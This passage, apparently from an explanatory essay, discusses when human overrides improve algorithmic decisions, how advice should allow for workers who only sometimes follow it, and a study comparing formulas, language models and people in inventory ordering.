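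This is harder than predicting which packers will take a bigger box, because the company has to predict whether an override would help, not just whether someone would make one. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, suggest using people's judgement to distinguish cases that an algorithm can't. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 for each of 50 orders, and a planner marks 20 of them as likely to sell more. If actual sales average 118 for those 20 and 88 for the other 30, she can see a difference that the forecasts miss, and the company should keep sending her such orders. If both groups average 100, her marks add nothing for orders of this kind.

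The filter could automate orders for which a planner's knowledge is rarely needed but vital when it is. Suppose planners' changes to orders for baby milk usually lose €1, but once in 1,000 orders a planner hears of a contamination scare and saves €5,000. On average, her review is worth about €4 an order. A filter based only on how often she improves the order would automate all of them. A filter based on the average gain would probably do the same if it were trained on 500 past orders, because there is a 61% chance that none of them involved a scare.

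More data would help, but automation reduces the amount collected, as with Alibaba's boxes. The company could keep sending the planner a small random sample of the automated orders, which would also keep her familiar with normal ones. She should also be able to stop any order in an emergency. Someone would have to check planners' reasons afterwards, because if they began declaring emergencies every day, they would in effect have unrestricted overrides again.

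### Advice for someone who may not follow it

Many decisions come in a sequence, and a worker may follow the software on Monday and ignore it on Wednesday. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that the best plan for a worker who always follows the advice can be the wrong one to recommend to a worker who sometimes ignores it.

Suppose a shop manager usually orders 20 crates of strawberries on Monday and none on Wednesday. After waste, this earns €100 a week. The best plan is to order 10 crates on Monday and 10 fresh ones on Wednesday, which earns €120. But if she follows Monday's advice and then returns to her old habit on Wednesday, the shop sells out and earns only €20. (If she ignores Monday's advice and orders 20, the software recommends nothing on Wednesday, so she earns her usual €100.)

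Let $\theta$ be the chance that she follows any one recommendation. Her average profit is

$$100(1-\theta) + \theta\,[120\theta + 20(1-\theta)].$$

If she follows half the recommendations, she earns €85, less than she would have earned without the software. The best plan earns her more than her usual approach only if she follows more than 80% of them.

The software could recommend a more cautious plan of 16 crates on Monday and 4 on Wednesday. Suppose this earns €110 if she follows both steps and €90 if she forgets Wednesday's order.

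| Chance of following each recommendation | Recommend her habit | Recommend the cautious plan | Recommend the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €100 | €99 | €84 |
| 70% | €100 | €103 | €93 |
| 95% | €100 | €109 | €114 |

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice generally changes in steps like these as adherence rises, and that software can compute the best advice efficiently. In their model, advice chosen this way never does worse than existing practice, since the software can always recommend existing practice. In their own numerical example, following the ideal advice every time raises the total return by 10%, but following it about half the time lowers the return by 45%. They also show that losses can be arbitrarily large in some problems. These constructed cases don't show how often companies lose money this way.

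Partial adherence can help if the algorithm and the old practice both make mistakes. In one example, a mixture of the two does better than either alone.

In the basic model, the chance that a manager follows advice is fixed. A real manager might follow the cautious plan more often because it is closer to what she usually does. She might also trust the software less if she discovers that it recommends 16 crates when it has calculated that 10 would be better. The hotel managers had similarly learned to discount exaggerated price recommendations.

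A low estimate of adherence can also perpetuate itself, unless the software occasionally tries recommending the better plan.

The strawberry problem may have a simpler solution. When the manager accepts the small order on Monday, the software could also schedule Wednesday's order, which she could cancel. The strawberries would then still arrive if she forgot about Wednesday.

### Adding a language model

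A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can use information that an ordinary stock formula ignores, such as the word "swimwear" in a product description and a date in September. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested whether this improves orders. They built 1,320 test cases, 720 with invented demand patterns and 600 from the sales of the clothing chain H&M. In a third of the cases, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving.

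The stock formula estimated demand from past sales and ordered enough to bring stock, including goods already on their way, up to a target. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the language model. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without holding leftover stock, and any overall loss scores 0.

| Method | All cases | Cases with possible lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
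| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Language model estimates demand, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.218 |
| Formula recommends, language model orders | 0.538 | 0.385 |

Lost orders explain much of the difference. If the target is 150 units, and the shop has 20 with another 100 on their way, the formula orders 30. If those 100 never arrive, the shop needs 130, but the formula still counts them as on their way. A language model can detect that the delivery is overdue.

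When deliveries were reliable, the best method was to have the language model estimate demand and the formula compute the order. The car-parts merchants divided the work with their inventory algorithm in a similar way. The language model also made some of the same mistakes as the planners. When demand only fluctuated around a steady average, the formula alone scored 0.802 and the language model alone 0.653, partly because the model sometimes mistook random variation for a trend. It also hardly changed how much it stocked when running out became more costly.

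In a classroom experiment, Baek and colleagues then asked 69 participants to play an ordering game based on three of the real products. Each participant was meant to play once for each product, with a different arrangement each time, but some didn't finish.

| Arrangement | Score without a person | Score with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Formula recommends, person decides | 0.376 | 0.466 |
| Formula and language model recommend, person decides | 0.482 | 0.534 |
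| Language model decides, person can give guidance every four periods | 0.482 | 0.464 |

People improved the results when they made the final decision and could override the language model without restriction, and they did best when they could also read its reasons. Occasional guidance didn't help.

Average scores could rise without anyone doing better than both the language model and their own unaided work, if weak players copied the model and strong ones ignored it. To rule this out, the researchers compared the distributions of scores. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of their own ordering and the model's, but only 40% score that low when working with the model. Then at least 40% must have done better than either ordering alone. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of people did so, depending on the product, although these estimates are imprecise.

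The participants didn't have the kind of local knowledge a merchant or driver has. They saw the same sales, dates and product descriptions as the language model, and helped by interpreting them better. For example, they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn, and sometimes noticed lost orders that the model had missed. The company in the game could have gained part of this benefit by programming a check for overdue deliveries.

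They also managed only one product at a time and could see what customers had wanted even after the stock ran out. A buyer with thousands of products has neither advantage. She might skim the language model's reasons and accept a plausible explanation for a bad order, especially if she no longer works out orders herself. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could change which arrangement works best. A company could randomly vary how many products each of its own buyers reviews, and see how many they can handle before their changes stop improving the orders.
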